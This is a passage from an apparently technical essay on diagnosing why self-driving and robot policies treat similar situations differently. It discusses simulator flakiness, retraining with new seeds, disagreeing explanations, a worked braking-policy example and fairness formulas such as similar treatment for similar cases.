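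The driving software can also contribute to differences between runs. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an unchanged scenario in which Apollo avoided a collision in 16 of 20 runs. In the other four, it pulled up beside a waiting car, turned left from a lane meant for going straight on, and hit that car. Apollo's planning module always produces the same plan from the same input, but its input depends on which messages from other modules have arrived when it starts calculating, and that timing varies.

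Huai and colleagues reconstructed the planner's inputs from recorded messages and could reproduce the faulty plans behind 658 collision failures every time. An engineer could use such recordings to find the first moment when the plans in a safe run and a crash differed, and compare the inputs. But the replay covers only one plan at a time and doesn't show what the car would have done next.

Flakiness also affects the evidence for fuzzers. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) found that many of Apollo's failures in the SVL simulator were not completely reproducible. Tang and colleagues used the same kind of set-up but did not report whether the violations they counted recurred on a second run.

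### How many runs a comparison needs

If a scenario ends in a collision 20% of the time, as the left-turn scenario apparently did, two runs of it will have different outcomes 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). An engineer who runs two scenarios only once each can therefore easily mistake chance for a difference in how the policy treats them.

The number of runs needed depends on how far apart the two failure rates are. The table gives the approximate number needed for at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

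| Failure rate in one scenario | Failure rate in the other | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5 |
| 20% | 50% | 40 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before an experiment, to check whether the simulator is flaky. Ten runs are enough for that purpose but not for comparing two scenarios with similar failure rates. A scenario that fails 20% of the time would pass all ten runs about one time in nine.

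Delta debugging multiplies the number of simulations needed. With 40 runs at each of its 16 steps, the school-bus search would take 640 simulations. At 12 minutes each, the average that Amini and colleagues recorded for TransFuser, that is 128 hours on one machine. If each step also had an independent 5% chance of a wrong verdict, the search would have a 56% chance of at least one.

Valle and colleagues save time by accepting promising reductions provisionally, checking them later with repeated runs, and going back if a check fails. They tested this on an elevator system, the rover and a learned robot-arm policy. The shortened scenarios often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they left out stretches where random variation could change the outcome. The method no longer guarantees that every remaining part is necessary.

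Some researchers discard flaky tests, as *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) did with the 1% to 5% it found. This is a poor choice for studying unequal treatment, because scenarios close to a switching point are especially likely to be flaky. Near such a point, the engineer should estimate how the probability of failure changes along the line instead of looking for one exact crossing. Repeated runs of one policy also cannot show how much its behaviour depends on the training seed.

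### From the simulator to the road

Even a perfectly repeatable result shows only how the software behaves in a simulator. The simulator may leave out the feature that matters, such as a reflection on a building, or make the task easier by telling the software exactly what each object is. A simulator that identifies objects for the software could not have reproduced the changing labels in the Tempe crash.

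Direct evidence on the size of this gap is scarce for cars. *SensoDat* (2024) mentions drone tests whose results differed between simulation and the real world, and also between simulations. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators and prioritizing results that match. This should filter out some of the flaky results and faults specific to one simulator, but two simulators can share a simplification. If neither reproduces glare from a low sun, the sun will appear to make no difference in both.

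Engineers can best use a simulated result as a prediction to test on a closed track. If the search identifies a parked van and a low sun as the causes, they can put a real van beside a real bus, wait for evening, and drive the car past repeatedly with and without the van. Narrowing the eight differences to two makes the track test practical.

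## Policies retrained on the same data

If a track test confirms that a car drives past a school bus when a van is beside it and the sun is low, the engineer knows what triggers the failure in this policy, but not whether the same training would usually produce it. To find out, the engineer can retrain the policy on the same data with a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, and test the new policy in the same two situations.

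Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order. It may also use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network at each step. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied these three sources of randomness one at a time and trained 100 classifiers for each. Changing the starting parameters often produced more conflicting predictions than changing the order or the dropout.

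The test is easiest to interpret for behaviour cloning, because the demonstrations stay fixed. In reinforcement learning, each new policy also collects its own experience, so a changed result may come from different data as well as different random choices.

### Measuring the asymmetry in each policy

For each retrained policy k, the engineer runs both situations many times and calculates

dₖ = (share of runs in which it stops for the first bus) − (share in which it stops for the second)

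The asymmetry persists across retraining if dₖ is large in nearly every policy, and disappears if dₖ is close to zero in nearly every one. Ten policies give only a rough estimate of how often it arises. At 95% confidence, it could still arise in up to 26% of trainings if none of the ten shows it, and it arises in at least 74% if all ten do.

One run per policy is not enough, because the same policy can give different outcomes in the same situation. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained four kinds of policy to make a real robot arm pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. In twelve cases, Cowling tested the same trained policy twice on the same ten arrangements of the balls. The outcome changed for 40 of the 120 arrangements, close to the 44 expected if every attempt were an independent draw. Simulators also add noise. In *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), five runs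 of the same scenario with the same seed gave two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2.

### Equally good models that disagree

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) introduced the term predictive multiplicity for problems where models that perform almost equally well make conflicting predictions. The best measurements come from medical images. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each network, varying only the last layer's random starting values. In their main experiments, all but two of the 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their group. Yet the copies' predictions conflicted on 1.2% of the images in one blood-cell test and 50% in one breast-ultrasound test.

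These percentages count an image as disputed even if only one copy in 50 differs from the rest, so they would rise with more copies. But the experiment varied only one source of randomness, and varying the others could have produced more disagreement.

Published figures for driving mostly measure average performance. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers trained a policy twelve times, and its success rate in simulated dense traffic varied by as much as 42% with the seed. The planner in *CLOVER* (2026) appears far more stable, as its average benchmark score differed by less than 0.02 points across three seeds. But a stable average can hide changes in single scenes, so anyone asking about two particular buses needs the results for each scene.

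In Cowling's results, four copies of a policy called SmolVLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds, failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of ten attempts. Once the arm had started, the copies succeeded at similar rates, as far as such small numbers can show. The seed seems to have mainly affected whether the arm started moving.

### Identical behaviour, different features

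Policies can also agree on every action and still depend on different parts of the input. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Some use the term more broadly for any set of different models that perform equally well.

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) looks for the effect in a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs before it runs out of fuel. The policy receives ten numbers, including the taxi's position, its fuel and the passenger's destination. It then chooses whether to drive in one of four directions, pick up the passenger or drop them off. After each job, the next passenger appears at one of four places, chosen at random.

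This randomness makes it hard to establish that two policies behave identically. One may succeed and the other fail only because their passengers appeared in different places, and even a thousand matching runs could miss a rare difference. Gross and colleagues avoided sampling altogether by using a model checker, a program that works through every possibility in a formal description of the environment:

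1. Start from the first state and ask the policy for its action.
2. Add every state that could follow that action, with its probability.
3. Repeat for each new state until there are no more to add.

The result is a Markov chain that contains every state the policy can reach and the probability of each move between them. An observer could not tell two policies with the same chain apart by watching them perform this task.

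Gross and colleagues used a model checker to calculate an optimal policy and recorded the policy's action in every state. They then trained 100 networks to imitate these records, each with a different seed. Of these, 82 had identical chains and always completed five jobs. The other 18 were faulty, even though the data gave a correct action for every state. They fell into nine groups, some of which never completed the jobs and others only some of the time.

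Gross and colleagues compared the 82 policies internally by calculating gradient saliency for each input, combining it over all the states in the training data, and ranking the ten inputs. Policies with identical behaviour often had different rankings. For example, fuel came second in some and third in others, and the taxi's horizontal position ranged from second to fourth.

These differences are weaker evidence than the identical chains. Gross and colleagues count any difference in ranking, but two inputs with almost equal scores can swap places without any important change in the network. Apicella and colleagues also caution that disagreement between attributions does not prove that two models work by different causal mechanisms. In the rankings that Gross and colleagues list, the most important input is always a flag marking the end of the task, which presumably does not change while the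 taxi still has decisions to make.

A second experiment gives firmer evidence that the policies differed. Gross and colleagues required five of the policies with identical behaviour to complete more jobs than in training. The table gives the probability of completing them all.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
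| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |

The longer task leads to states outside the original chains, where nothing had required the policies to agree. So even if two policies treat a pair of school buses alike in every test, an investigator can't assume that they will do so on an unfamiliar road. Gross and colleagues did not check whether a policy's ranking predicted when it would fail, which would have shown whether the rankings captured anything useful.

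### Conflicting explanations of driving scenes

The taxi's world is tiny, but *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement between explanations on 2,131 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recordings from real roads. The models received each scene as a set of relations between objects, such as "very close", rather than as images. They had to link the car's action, such as steering left slowly, to the object that caused it.

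Spieker and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees, which process the car and one other object at a time, and graph neural networks, which process all the objects together. All 100 tree models and 32 of the 116 networks performed within 5% of the best. For each scene, the researchers used SHAP to rank 42 features for the trees and 45 for the networks.

They measured agreement with Kendall's W. For m models that each rank n features,

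W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

S measures how unequal the features' rank totals are. Each feature's total is the sum of its ranks across all the models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if all the models give the same ranking, and averages 1/m if the rankings are random.

| Models | W, all predictions | W, correct predictions only |
|---|---|---|
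| Decision trees | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Graph neural networks | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Random rankings by 32 models would give about 0.03, so the neural networks agreed only slightly more than chance. The rise to 0.14 may not reflect better agreement, because fewer models are correct in any given scene, and chance alone produces a higher value when fewer models are compared.

The models agreed much better about the few most influential features than about the full ranking, so much of the disagreement may concern features that hardly matter. Spieker and colleagues suggest that several features may carry the same information, so that different models can use different ones equally well, and that the neural networks may have had more capacity than the task needed. Two classes of model are too few to support their conclusion that the ambiguity is inherent in the problem, especially since models in one class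 agreed with each other much more than models in the other did. The models also interpreted recorded scenes rather than driving.

### How quickly similar runs separate

Another difficulty with a policy that drives or walks is that runs from nearly identical starts can separate, as the walking figure's did. The maximal Lyapunov exponent λ is the rate at which a tiny gap between two runs grows. If λ is positive, the gap doubles on average every 0.69/λ steps, and if λ is negative, the gap shrinks.

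Young and Pugeault estimated λ by shifting the simulated body's state by 0.0001 and following the gap for 1,000 steps, scaling it back down every ten steps to keep it small. They averaged the results over 20 starting states and trained each policy with three seeds. For a walking figure controlled by a policy trained with Dreamer V3, a reinforcement learning method, λ was 0.1614. At that rate, a gap of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 57 steps.

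*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) says predictions become effectively meaningless beyond a time of 1/λ, which is about six steps here. The useful horizon also depends on how precisely the starting state is measured, but a measurement ten times as precise would extend the forecast by only 14 steps.

A policy with a positive exponent can still perform well, and the two runs can still end the same way. Young and Pugeault found that the walking runs diverged but stayed within a limited range of movements. Many of those movements earn similar rewards, though some runs did much worse than others.

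In their later paper *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) argue that one cause is the usual rewards, which leave parts of the body unconstrained. The reward for making a simulated humanoid walk, for instance, depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso. They continued the training with a reward for staying close to the best of 128 recorded runs. For a policy trained with the method SAC, λ fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034, which lengthened the doubling time from under four steps to about 200. The policy also walked slightly better than before. The new reward did not always work. With another training method, it left λ about the same for a simpler walking figure.

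This sensitivity complicates the retraining test. If every retrained policy is sensitive, one may fall from the first starting state and another from the second. The original asymmetry would then seem to vanish, although every policy has the same weakness. The engineer should therefore measure λ for each policy, start many runs from slightly shifted copies of each situation, and compare the failure rates.

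### Accidents of training and shared causes

If a policy treats two similar situations differently and the difference vanishes on retraining, it seems to have come from randomness in training. The deployed policy may still show the difference every time, because its parameters no longer change. If about half of the retrained policies show the difference, the data probably don't determine whether a policy treats the two situations alike, and more demonstrations of such situations might resolve the ambiguity.

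An asymmetry that persists across retrained policies has a cause they share, which could be a real difference between the situations or a spurious cue in the data. For example, retraining the bookshelf robot on the same demonstrations would probably reproduce its mistaken horizontal pull at white shelves. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 copies of a network classified wrongly, so even unanimous agreement doesn't guarantee that the models are right.

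Cowling traced a persistent fault to pauses in the training demonstrations. Ten Diffusion Policy models trained with different seeds failed to move the arm in 106 of 110 attempts, which showed that the fault was not an accident of the seed. The demonstrations typically began with 2.8 seconds in which the operator had not yet moved, and the policies had apparently learned to stay still in the starting position. After Cowling cut these pauses from the same demonstrations and trained new models, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts.

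The pauses were only part of the cause, because two other kinds of policy learned from the untrimmed demonstrations and started in all 610 attempts. So when a difference persists across seeds, it is worth changing the type of network as well as the data.

### The deployed policy and its siblings

One objection to retraining is that investigators have to explain the policy that was on the road, and retraining replaces the model that the congruent question is about. The objection is correct about mechanisms. The taxi policies suggest that even a retrained policy with identical behaviour may depend on different features, so an investigator who wants to know which feature made the deployed car drive past the bus has to test the deployed network.

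Retraining on the same data is a way to find out why training produced a policy with this asymmetry, which affects the choice of remedy. If the asymmetry is an accident of training, replacing the policy with another one trained on the same data may remove it, though the new policy may have other accidental asymmetries. If the asymmetry comes from the data, every replacement is likely to have it until somebody changes the data.

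Computing time is a more serious obstacle for large policies. Cowling needed 10.6 hours on a data-centre graphics processor to adapt π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy with about 4.1 billion parameters, to the ball task. Training ten siblings would take more than four days on one such processor, before any tests on the robot. This would repeat only the last stage of training, and all ten would start from the same pretrained network. They could therefore all keep a spurious cue learned in pretraining, even if a different pretraining seed would have removed it. Influence functions avoid retraining, but they estimate the effect of changing the data rather than the seed.

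Training smaller versions of the policy would take less compute, but their copies may not disagree about the same cases as full-size copies. Lockfisch and colleagues compared a small and a large version of one network on three sets of medical images where both were about equally accurate. On between 2% and 5% of the images, copies of one version disagreed with each other while copies of the other version agreed. Small versions can therefore indicate roughly how common seed-dependent decisions are, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular decision depended on the seed.

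## The methods compared on one pair of cases

Researchers tested the methods described so far on different policies, including ones for a robot at a bookshelf and a simulated taxi, so their results don't show whether two methods would agree about the same pair of cases. We can compare the methods on an invented policy that is small enough to check by hand.

### An invented braking policy

Suppose a car brakes whenever the score

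s = 4p − t + 2g − 2

is positive. Here p is the car's confidence that a pedestrian is ahead, from 0 to 1, t is the number of seconds before it would reach the pedestrian, and g is the brightness of the background, also from 0 to 1.

| | p | t | g | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Brakes |
| Case B | 0.78 | 2.0 | 0.30 | −0.28 | Drives on |

Most people would expect the car to brake in both cases, because the pedestrian is equally close and the car is almost equally sure of seeing one. Anyone who can read the formula will suspect that brightness caused the difference. An engineer with a real network has no such formula, so it matters which methods would lead the engineer to suspect brightness too.

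### Attributions, edits and swaps

If a policy's output is a weighted sum of its features, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its baseline value. The table gives the Shapley values for two baselines, one with every feature at zero and one with the feature values of case B.

| Calculation | p | t | g | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, compared with zero | 3.20 | −2.00 | 1.40 | 2.60 |
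| Case B, compared with zero | 3.12 | −2.00 | 0.60 | 1.72 |
| Case A, compared with case B | 0.08 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

With the zero baseline, pedestrian confidence ranks first in both cases. With case B as the baseline, brightness accounts for 0.80 of the 0.88 difference. An engineer who saw only the zero-baseline rankings might conclude that the policy was working as intended. Subtracting the second row from the first gives the third only because this policy adds up its inputs. The same subtraction gave a wrong result for the stop arm and the daylight, which had to be present together.

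Gradient saliency doesn't help explain why the car acts differently in A and B. The slopes are 4, 1 and 2 in every scene, ignoring signs, so the two maps are identical.

A counterfactual search on case B has to raise the score by just over 0.28. The nearest solution by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes, divides that rise among the features according to their weights:

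change = 0.28 × (4, −1, 2) / (4² + 1² + 2²)

Confidence rises by about 0.053, brightness rises by 0.027 and the time falls by 0.013 seconds. The explanation would be that the car would have braked if its confidence in the pedestrian had been a little higher. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the car braked only in case A, because the edited scene has a confidence of about 0.83 and the car braked in case A at 0.80.

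The result also depends on the units. If the engineer measures time in minutes, the nearest solution lowers the time by about 0.28 seconds and changes almost nothing else. The time was the same in both cases, so it fails Lipton's difference condition.

Swapping values between the two cases avoids these problems, because it needs no measure of distance.

| Scene | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Case B with A's brightness | 0.52 | Brakes |
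| Case B with A's confidence | −0.20 | Drives on |
| Case A with B's brightness | −0.20 | Drives on |
| Case A with B's confidence | 0.52 | Brakes |

The action follows the brightness in all four scenes. When only the brightness varies in case B, the policy switches actions at g = 0.44. In case A it switches at 0.40, because the car detects the pedestrian with slightly higher confidence.

Swaps are harder to make in a real scene, where features affect each other. Cameras capture less detail in the dark, so brightening case B would probably raise the car's confidence too. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters something else that matters. Here the side effect would be informative. If the darker background caused the whole drop in confidence, brightness would account for all of the 0.88 difference, 0.80 directly and 0.08 through confidence. An engineer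 can separate the two effects by changing the image and recording p, then running the rest of the policy with p held at its old value. This is possible only if the policy has a separate p, as modular systems usually do.

### Two policies that treat the cases alike

Suppose influence scores point to a group of demonstrations, and retraining without them cuts the weight on brightness from 2 to 0.2. How the retrained car behaves depends on the constant in the formula, which sets how much evidence the car needs before it brakes.

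| Policy | Score in A | Score in B | Gap | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | −0.28 | 0.88 | Brakes only in A |
| Brightness weight 0.2, constant −2 | −0.66 | −0.82 | 0.16 | Drives on in both |
| Brightness weight 0.2, constant −1 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 | Brakes in both |

Both retrained policies treat the two cases alike, and the gap between the two cases' scores is the same in both policies, but one policy drives at the pedestrian in both cases. In the original policy, brightness contributed 1.4 points towards braking in case A, and without those points the score no longer reaches the old threshold. An engineer who tracked only the gap therefore could not tell which retrained policy is better.

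Retraining adjusts the constant too, but only as far as the remaining demonstrations require. Removing data can make a policy worse. On one of Agia and colleagues' simulated tasks, removing almost any demonstration lowered success, while on another, about 15% of the data was enough for the best result.

### A common target

The methods disagree in this example partly because they explain different things. Attribution from a zero baseline explains the score in one case, the counterfactual search explains how to reverse one action, and only the comparison of A with B explains the difference. Rachum and colleagues argued in March 2026 that this problem is general. They cite an earlier warning that researchers often propose explanation methods without defining what the methods are meant to explain, which makes it hard to apply several methods to one phenomenon and compare the results.

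Three pooled surveys of explanation methods for reinforcement learning show that the methods vary widely in what they explain. The largest groups were 192 papers that explain a whole policy and 105 that explain a single action. None of the surveyed methods lets a user name a recurring behaviour and ask for an explanation of it. An example of such a behaviour is a music service playing the same song for 10% of requests, where the habit needs explaining even though no single choice of the song does.

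Their remedy is to have every method explain the same number, which they call a behaviour measure and write as m(π). Two of their measures correspond to the two kinds of contrastive question:

- Congruent: m(π) = π(a|o₁) − π(a|o₂), how much likelier action a is in situation o₁ than in o₂.
- Alternative: m(π) = π(a₁|o) − π(a₂|o), how much likelier action a₁ is than a₂ in one situation o.

For the braking policy, the congruent measure is 1, since the car always brakes in A and never in B. Methods that need gradients can't use this measure, because a tiny change in the weights leaves it at 1, but they could use the 0.88 gap between the scores. Shapley values would divide that gap among the features, influence scores would divide it among the training examples, and a method like COUNTERPOL would look for a small change to the policy that closes it.

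The last of these can go wrong. The smallest change to the weights that fully closes the gap, measured by the sum of squared changes, lowers the weight on brightness from 2 to about −0.19 and the weight on confidence from 4 to 3.89. Both scores are then −1.02, so the car brakes for neither pedestrian. An investigator should therefore aim for both a small gap and a positive score in case B.

Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could be adapted but do not implement an explanation method. They provide a driving simulator with a sample measure built from six hand-picked scenes in which the chosen action led to a crash two steps later. There is no evidence yet that methods given the same target would agree, or that people would find the explanations useful.

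The choice of scenes can also distort a measure. A measure of overtaking built from scenes with another car 20 metres ahead would be too low for a policy that overtakes at 10 metres. A behaviour measure also depends only on the probabilities of actions, not their consequences. The robot that slid every recycling bin did the same thing whether or not the weight inside had shifted, so the congruent measure would be zero even though the results differed. For a complaint about results, the investigator has to measure results over many runs.

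Even when two methods explain the same target, a ranking is hard to compare with an edited picture. Rachum and colleagues recommend user studies with objective measures of success. In slides on OCTET, the car-parts maker Valeo (2025) defines understanding a model as being able to predict its decisions. The invented policy can illustrate a test of this ability. In a third case, identical to A except for a brightness of 0.35, the score is −0.10 and the car drives on. Somebody who knew only that confidence ranked first would probably predict braking, while somebody who knew that brightness accounted for most of the difference between A and B would have a reason to doubt that prediction.

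### The seven cases side by side

The real cases differ in what the investigators asked, what they had access to and what they changed.

| Case | Question answered | Access needed | What was changed | What was established | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and school buses | Why did cars drive off after one software release and not before? | Waymo's logs and software versions | The software, from one release to the next | By Waymo's account, new predictions and an older feature together made some cars leave | Other causes of the same violation; more buses on the road in term time |
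| Uber in Tempe | Why did the car hit her rather than stop? Why did its prediction change from moment to moment? | Company logs and knowledge of the design | The driver and the software, by calculation, simulation and track test | Discarding an object's history changed its predicted path | A finding of probable cause that leaves the changing predictions out |
| Atari agents, Atrey and colleagues | Which parts of the screen affect the next action? | The network and a game that can be edited | The state of the game | One agent depended on the displayed score | Treating a bright area of the map as a reason |
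| Street images, Jacob and colleagues and Zemni and colleagues | What change to the picture would have reversed the decision? | The network and an image generator | The picture | A green light alone could turn "stop" into "move forward" | Other edits that work as well; features that two real scenes share |
| Bookshelf, Agia and colleagues | Which demonstrations helped or harmed success? | Demonstrations, parameters and 25 runs | The training data | Success rose from 44% to 84% without half the demonstrations | A ranking that does not identify the harmful feature |
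| Scenario fuzzing, Tang and colleagues | Which traffic makes the car break a rule? | The driving software and a simulator | The simulated traffic | Many violations, each with the scenario that produced it | Flaky runs; estimated effects that nobody tested |
| Taxi policies, Gross and colleagues | Does the same data always produce the same policy? | Training data and a formal model of the task | The random seed | 82 of 100 policies behaved identically, many with different feature rankings | Agreement that ends when the task changes |

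The fourth column matters most for judging the evidence, because a study gives strong evidence about what its investigators changed and much weaker evidence about everything else. The bookshelf experiment is therefore better evidence about the demonstrations than about the white background, and the fuzzing study is better evidence about violations than about the effects of particular vehicles.

Differences in access explain much of the rest. The research teams could work directly with their networks and rerun any case. The official investigations concern real harm and events on real streets, but the investigators relied on companies for logs and most software tests. As a result, none of the seven cases traces a pair of real road events all the way from the sensor data to the different actions, although Tempe comes closest.

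### An order of work

An investigator with full access should start with tests that take little effort and could end the inquiry, and search the training data only once there is a suspected cause to look for.

1. Sort the incidents by cause as far as the logs allow, using the software version, any instructions from remote workers and the state of the brakes. Sorting by outcome is unreliable, because the same violation can have different causes and one cause can produce different violations. One bug that Kim and colleagues found caused collisions in some scenarios and made the car leave its lane in others, depending on the place and on nearby objects.
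2. Find a comparable case in which the policy acted well, and decide what to explain: an action or a result, and the gap as well as the level. It is best to ask for the good cases early, because a company has less reason to keep recordings of uneventful drives.
3. Replay both cases through the stored policy several times. If the action varies between identical replays, chance may be the whole explanation, and every later test will need many runs. If both replays give the same action, the cause probably lies outside the policy or in something the recording lacks.
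4. List the differences between the cases and swap them in both directions, by halves if there are many. Swapping comes before the more elaborate methods because it tests the deployed network directly and requires neither gradients nor training data.
5. If the list is too long or the swaps change nothing, use attribution or a counterfactual search to suggest new suspects. The other case should be the baseline, and the search should change only features that differ. Another option is to look for the objects behind a decision by intervening on the scene, an approach that *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes. Any suspect then goes back to step 4 for testing.
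6. Vary the suspect alone to find the switching point, and let the car drive on in simulation from either side of it. The switching point shows how many other scenes are affected. If the policy ignores pedestrians below a brightness of 0.44, the problem extends to every dusk. The simulated drive shows whether the different action caused the different result.
7. Look for the source in training. Agia and colleagues put the cost of scoring a full set of demonstrations at about that of training the policy, and the scores are easier to interpret once the engineer knows which feature to look for. Retraining without the suspected demonstrations tests the scores, and retraining with new seeds shows whether the fault was an accident.
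8. Test the repaired policy on both cases and on close variants, and check that it acts correctly as well as consistently.

Comparing retrained policies in step 7 can also show whether the data were good enough. None of the five taxi policies that Gross and colleagues tested on longer tasks could complete nine jobs. But when the researchers allowed any action that at least one of the five would take, they found a way to complete all ten with certainty. Together, the five had therefore learned the right actions from that data, although no single policy had learned all of them. A majority vote among the five failed at eight jobs, because sometimes only a minority chose the right action.

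The order best suits a company's own engineers. A regulator can do the first two steps from documents but has to ask the company to do most of the others. The regulator should specify the swaps in advance so that the company doesn't choose only favourable ones. An outside researcher with a video can do little more than propose differences to test. When people are in danger, the company should restrict the cars before it has an explanation, as the Austin school district demanded of Waymo. Step 3 is worth doing even then, because it takes hours rather than months and shows whether the fault can be reproduced.

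## Telling a principled distinction from an arbitrary one

When swaps show that a car brakes for a pedestrian in front of a bright wall and drives on in front of a dark one, nobody needs a theory to call the distinction arbitrary. Other distinctions are harder to judge, and people who disagree about them may be disagreeing about different things. It helps to ask four questions separately:

1. Does the difference in outcome repeat?
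2. Which difference between the situations produces it?
3. Does that difference have the same effect elsewhere?
4. Does the task, the law or safety give a reason for it to have that effect?

Replays show whether the outcome repeats, and swaps or delta debugging can find the difference that produces it. To learn whether that difference has the same effect elsewhere, an engineer makes the same change in many other scenes and counts how often the action changes. If the action nearly always changes, the policy has learned a rule, which may be good or bad. If it changes in only one scene, that scene was probably already close to the point where the policy switches actions, so almost any small change would have had the same effect.

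None of these methods can show whether there is a good reason for the effect. Suppose one state requires oncoming traffic to stop for a school bus even across a central barrier, and the neighbouring state does not. A policy stops on undivided roads and drives on where there is a barrier. This distinction is lawful in one state and illegal in the other, but no test that examines only the policy can detect the difference, because the policy's parameters, training data and behaviour in every test are the same in both states.

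The training objective isn't enough to show whether a distinction is principled, because people wrote the objective and may have written it badly. Demonstrations aren't enough either, because they record what drivers did, and human drivers in Austin also passed stopped school buses.

Writing down a standard takes a lot of work, even for simple scenes. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) labels the objects in recorded traffic by their relevance to the car. An object is "active" if removing it would change what the car does, and "dormant" if it has no effect now but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian at the kerb who might step out. Anything else in view, such as a van parked well out of the way, is a "distractor". A language model proposed the labels, and people reviewed them and corrected at least one thing in 46% of 3,189 scenes. The labels describe what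 influenced the car that made the recording, which may not be what should have influenced it.

### Similar treatment for similar cases

The best-known attempt to turn fair treatment into a formula comes from research on decisions about people. Dwork and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, required similar individuals to receive similar treatment. For any two individuals x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

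M(x) lists the probability that the system gives x each possible outcome. D measures how far apart two such lists are, and d measures how different x and y are for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. If x and y are traffic scenes and the car can only stop or go, D is the difference between its probabilities of stopping in the two scenes.

The formula doesn't specify the distance measure d, and the result depends almost entirely on which one is chosen. The table uses invented numbers to compare two ways of measuring the distance between scenes with a school bus.

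| Change to the scene | d as the share of pixels that change | d as a change in legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| The bus folds in its stop arm | 0.001 | 1 |
| The camera moves slightly | 0.6 | 0 |

If d measures the distance between two cases by counting the pixels that differ, the car's probability of stopping may change by at most 0.001 when the school bus's stop arm folds in, but by as much as 0.6 when the camera moves. If d instead measures how much the legal duty to stop differs, the car may respond fully to the arm but must ignore the camera's movement.

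Dwork and colleagues assumed that someone would supply d for each task. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) relaxes the condition by a small tolerance and warns that the right d will often not be a simple function of the features the system receives. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) describes a proposal to bring in a human arbiter. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that individuals who are similar in one context may not be similar in another, and that the condition gives little guidance on individuals who are not similar.

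The condition has two more weaknesses when applied to driving. A policy that drives past every school bus satisfies the condition, whatever d is, because it treats all of them the same. Any policy with a sharp switching point violates the condition there, unless d jumps at the same place. For example, if d is the difference between two obstacle distances in metres, divided by 60, a car that always brakes for an obstacle 0 metres away and never brakes for one 60 metres away can satisfy the condition only if its probability of braking falls evenly over the whole range. It would then ignore an obstacle at 15 metres a quarter of the time. Gradual probabilities may suit choosing which advertisement to show, but they are dangerous for braking.

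The condition is more useful for groups of scenes. Dwork and colleagues showed that, under the condition, the stopping rates of two groups cannot differ by more than the Earthmover distance between them. Here, that distance is the average d between paired scenes when the two groups are matched to make this average as small as possible. Suppose a car stops for 99% of school buses by day and 90% at dusk, while the two groups of scenes are only 0.02 apart. The stopping rates differ by 0.09, so some pairs must violate the condition, even if nobody has found one.

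### Is "treat like cases alike" empty?

The trouble with d is an instance of an older objection. The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in 1982 that the principle of treating like cases alike has no content of its own. If "alike" meant alike in every respect, the principle would apply to nobody, and if it meant alike in some respect, everybody would have to get the same treatment. It must therefore mean alike in the respects that matter, and we need a further rule to determine which those are. Once we have that rule, we can apply it to each person directly, so comparing them adds nothing.

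Traffic law is the rule for passing a school bus. A car that passes a bus with its stop arm out breaks the law whether or not another car stopped for another bus.

The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky replies in *In Defense of Equality* that equality is insufficient by itself but not meaningless. He considers it the only concept from which we learn that a difference in treatment matters at all. Christopher Peters agrees with Westen that the usual principle of equality is a tautology, but identifies another that is not, in which the way one person was treated is itself a reason for how to treat the next. That principle would be a poor guide for cars, because having passed one bus illegally is no reason to pass another.

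Burton, in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, uses Westen's method to criticize rules. The United States Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. To decide whether this protects someone who hangs the state governor in effigy, a court has to choose the rule that governs the case, decide what "speech" covers, describe the facts, and interpret that description. The wording of the rule doesn't determine any of these choices. Burton thinks courts make them by asking which settled cases the new one resembles, so rules and comparisons depend equally on each other.

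Burton's point applies to unclear cases in traffic law, such as when a stop arm is half folded or its lights have failed. In clear cases Westen seems to be right, because passing the bus is illegal regardless of what the car does at a second bus. The second bus provides evidence about the car, because stopping for one bus and passing the other shows that the car can stop and that something other than the legal duty affected what it did.

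### When arbitrariness wrongs someone

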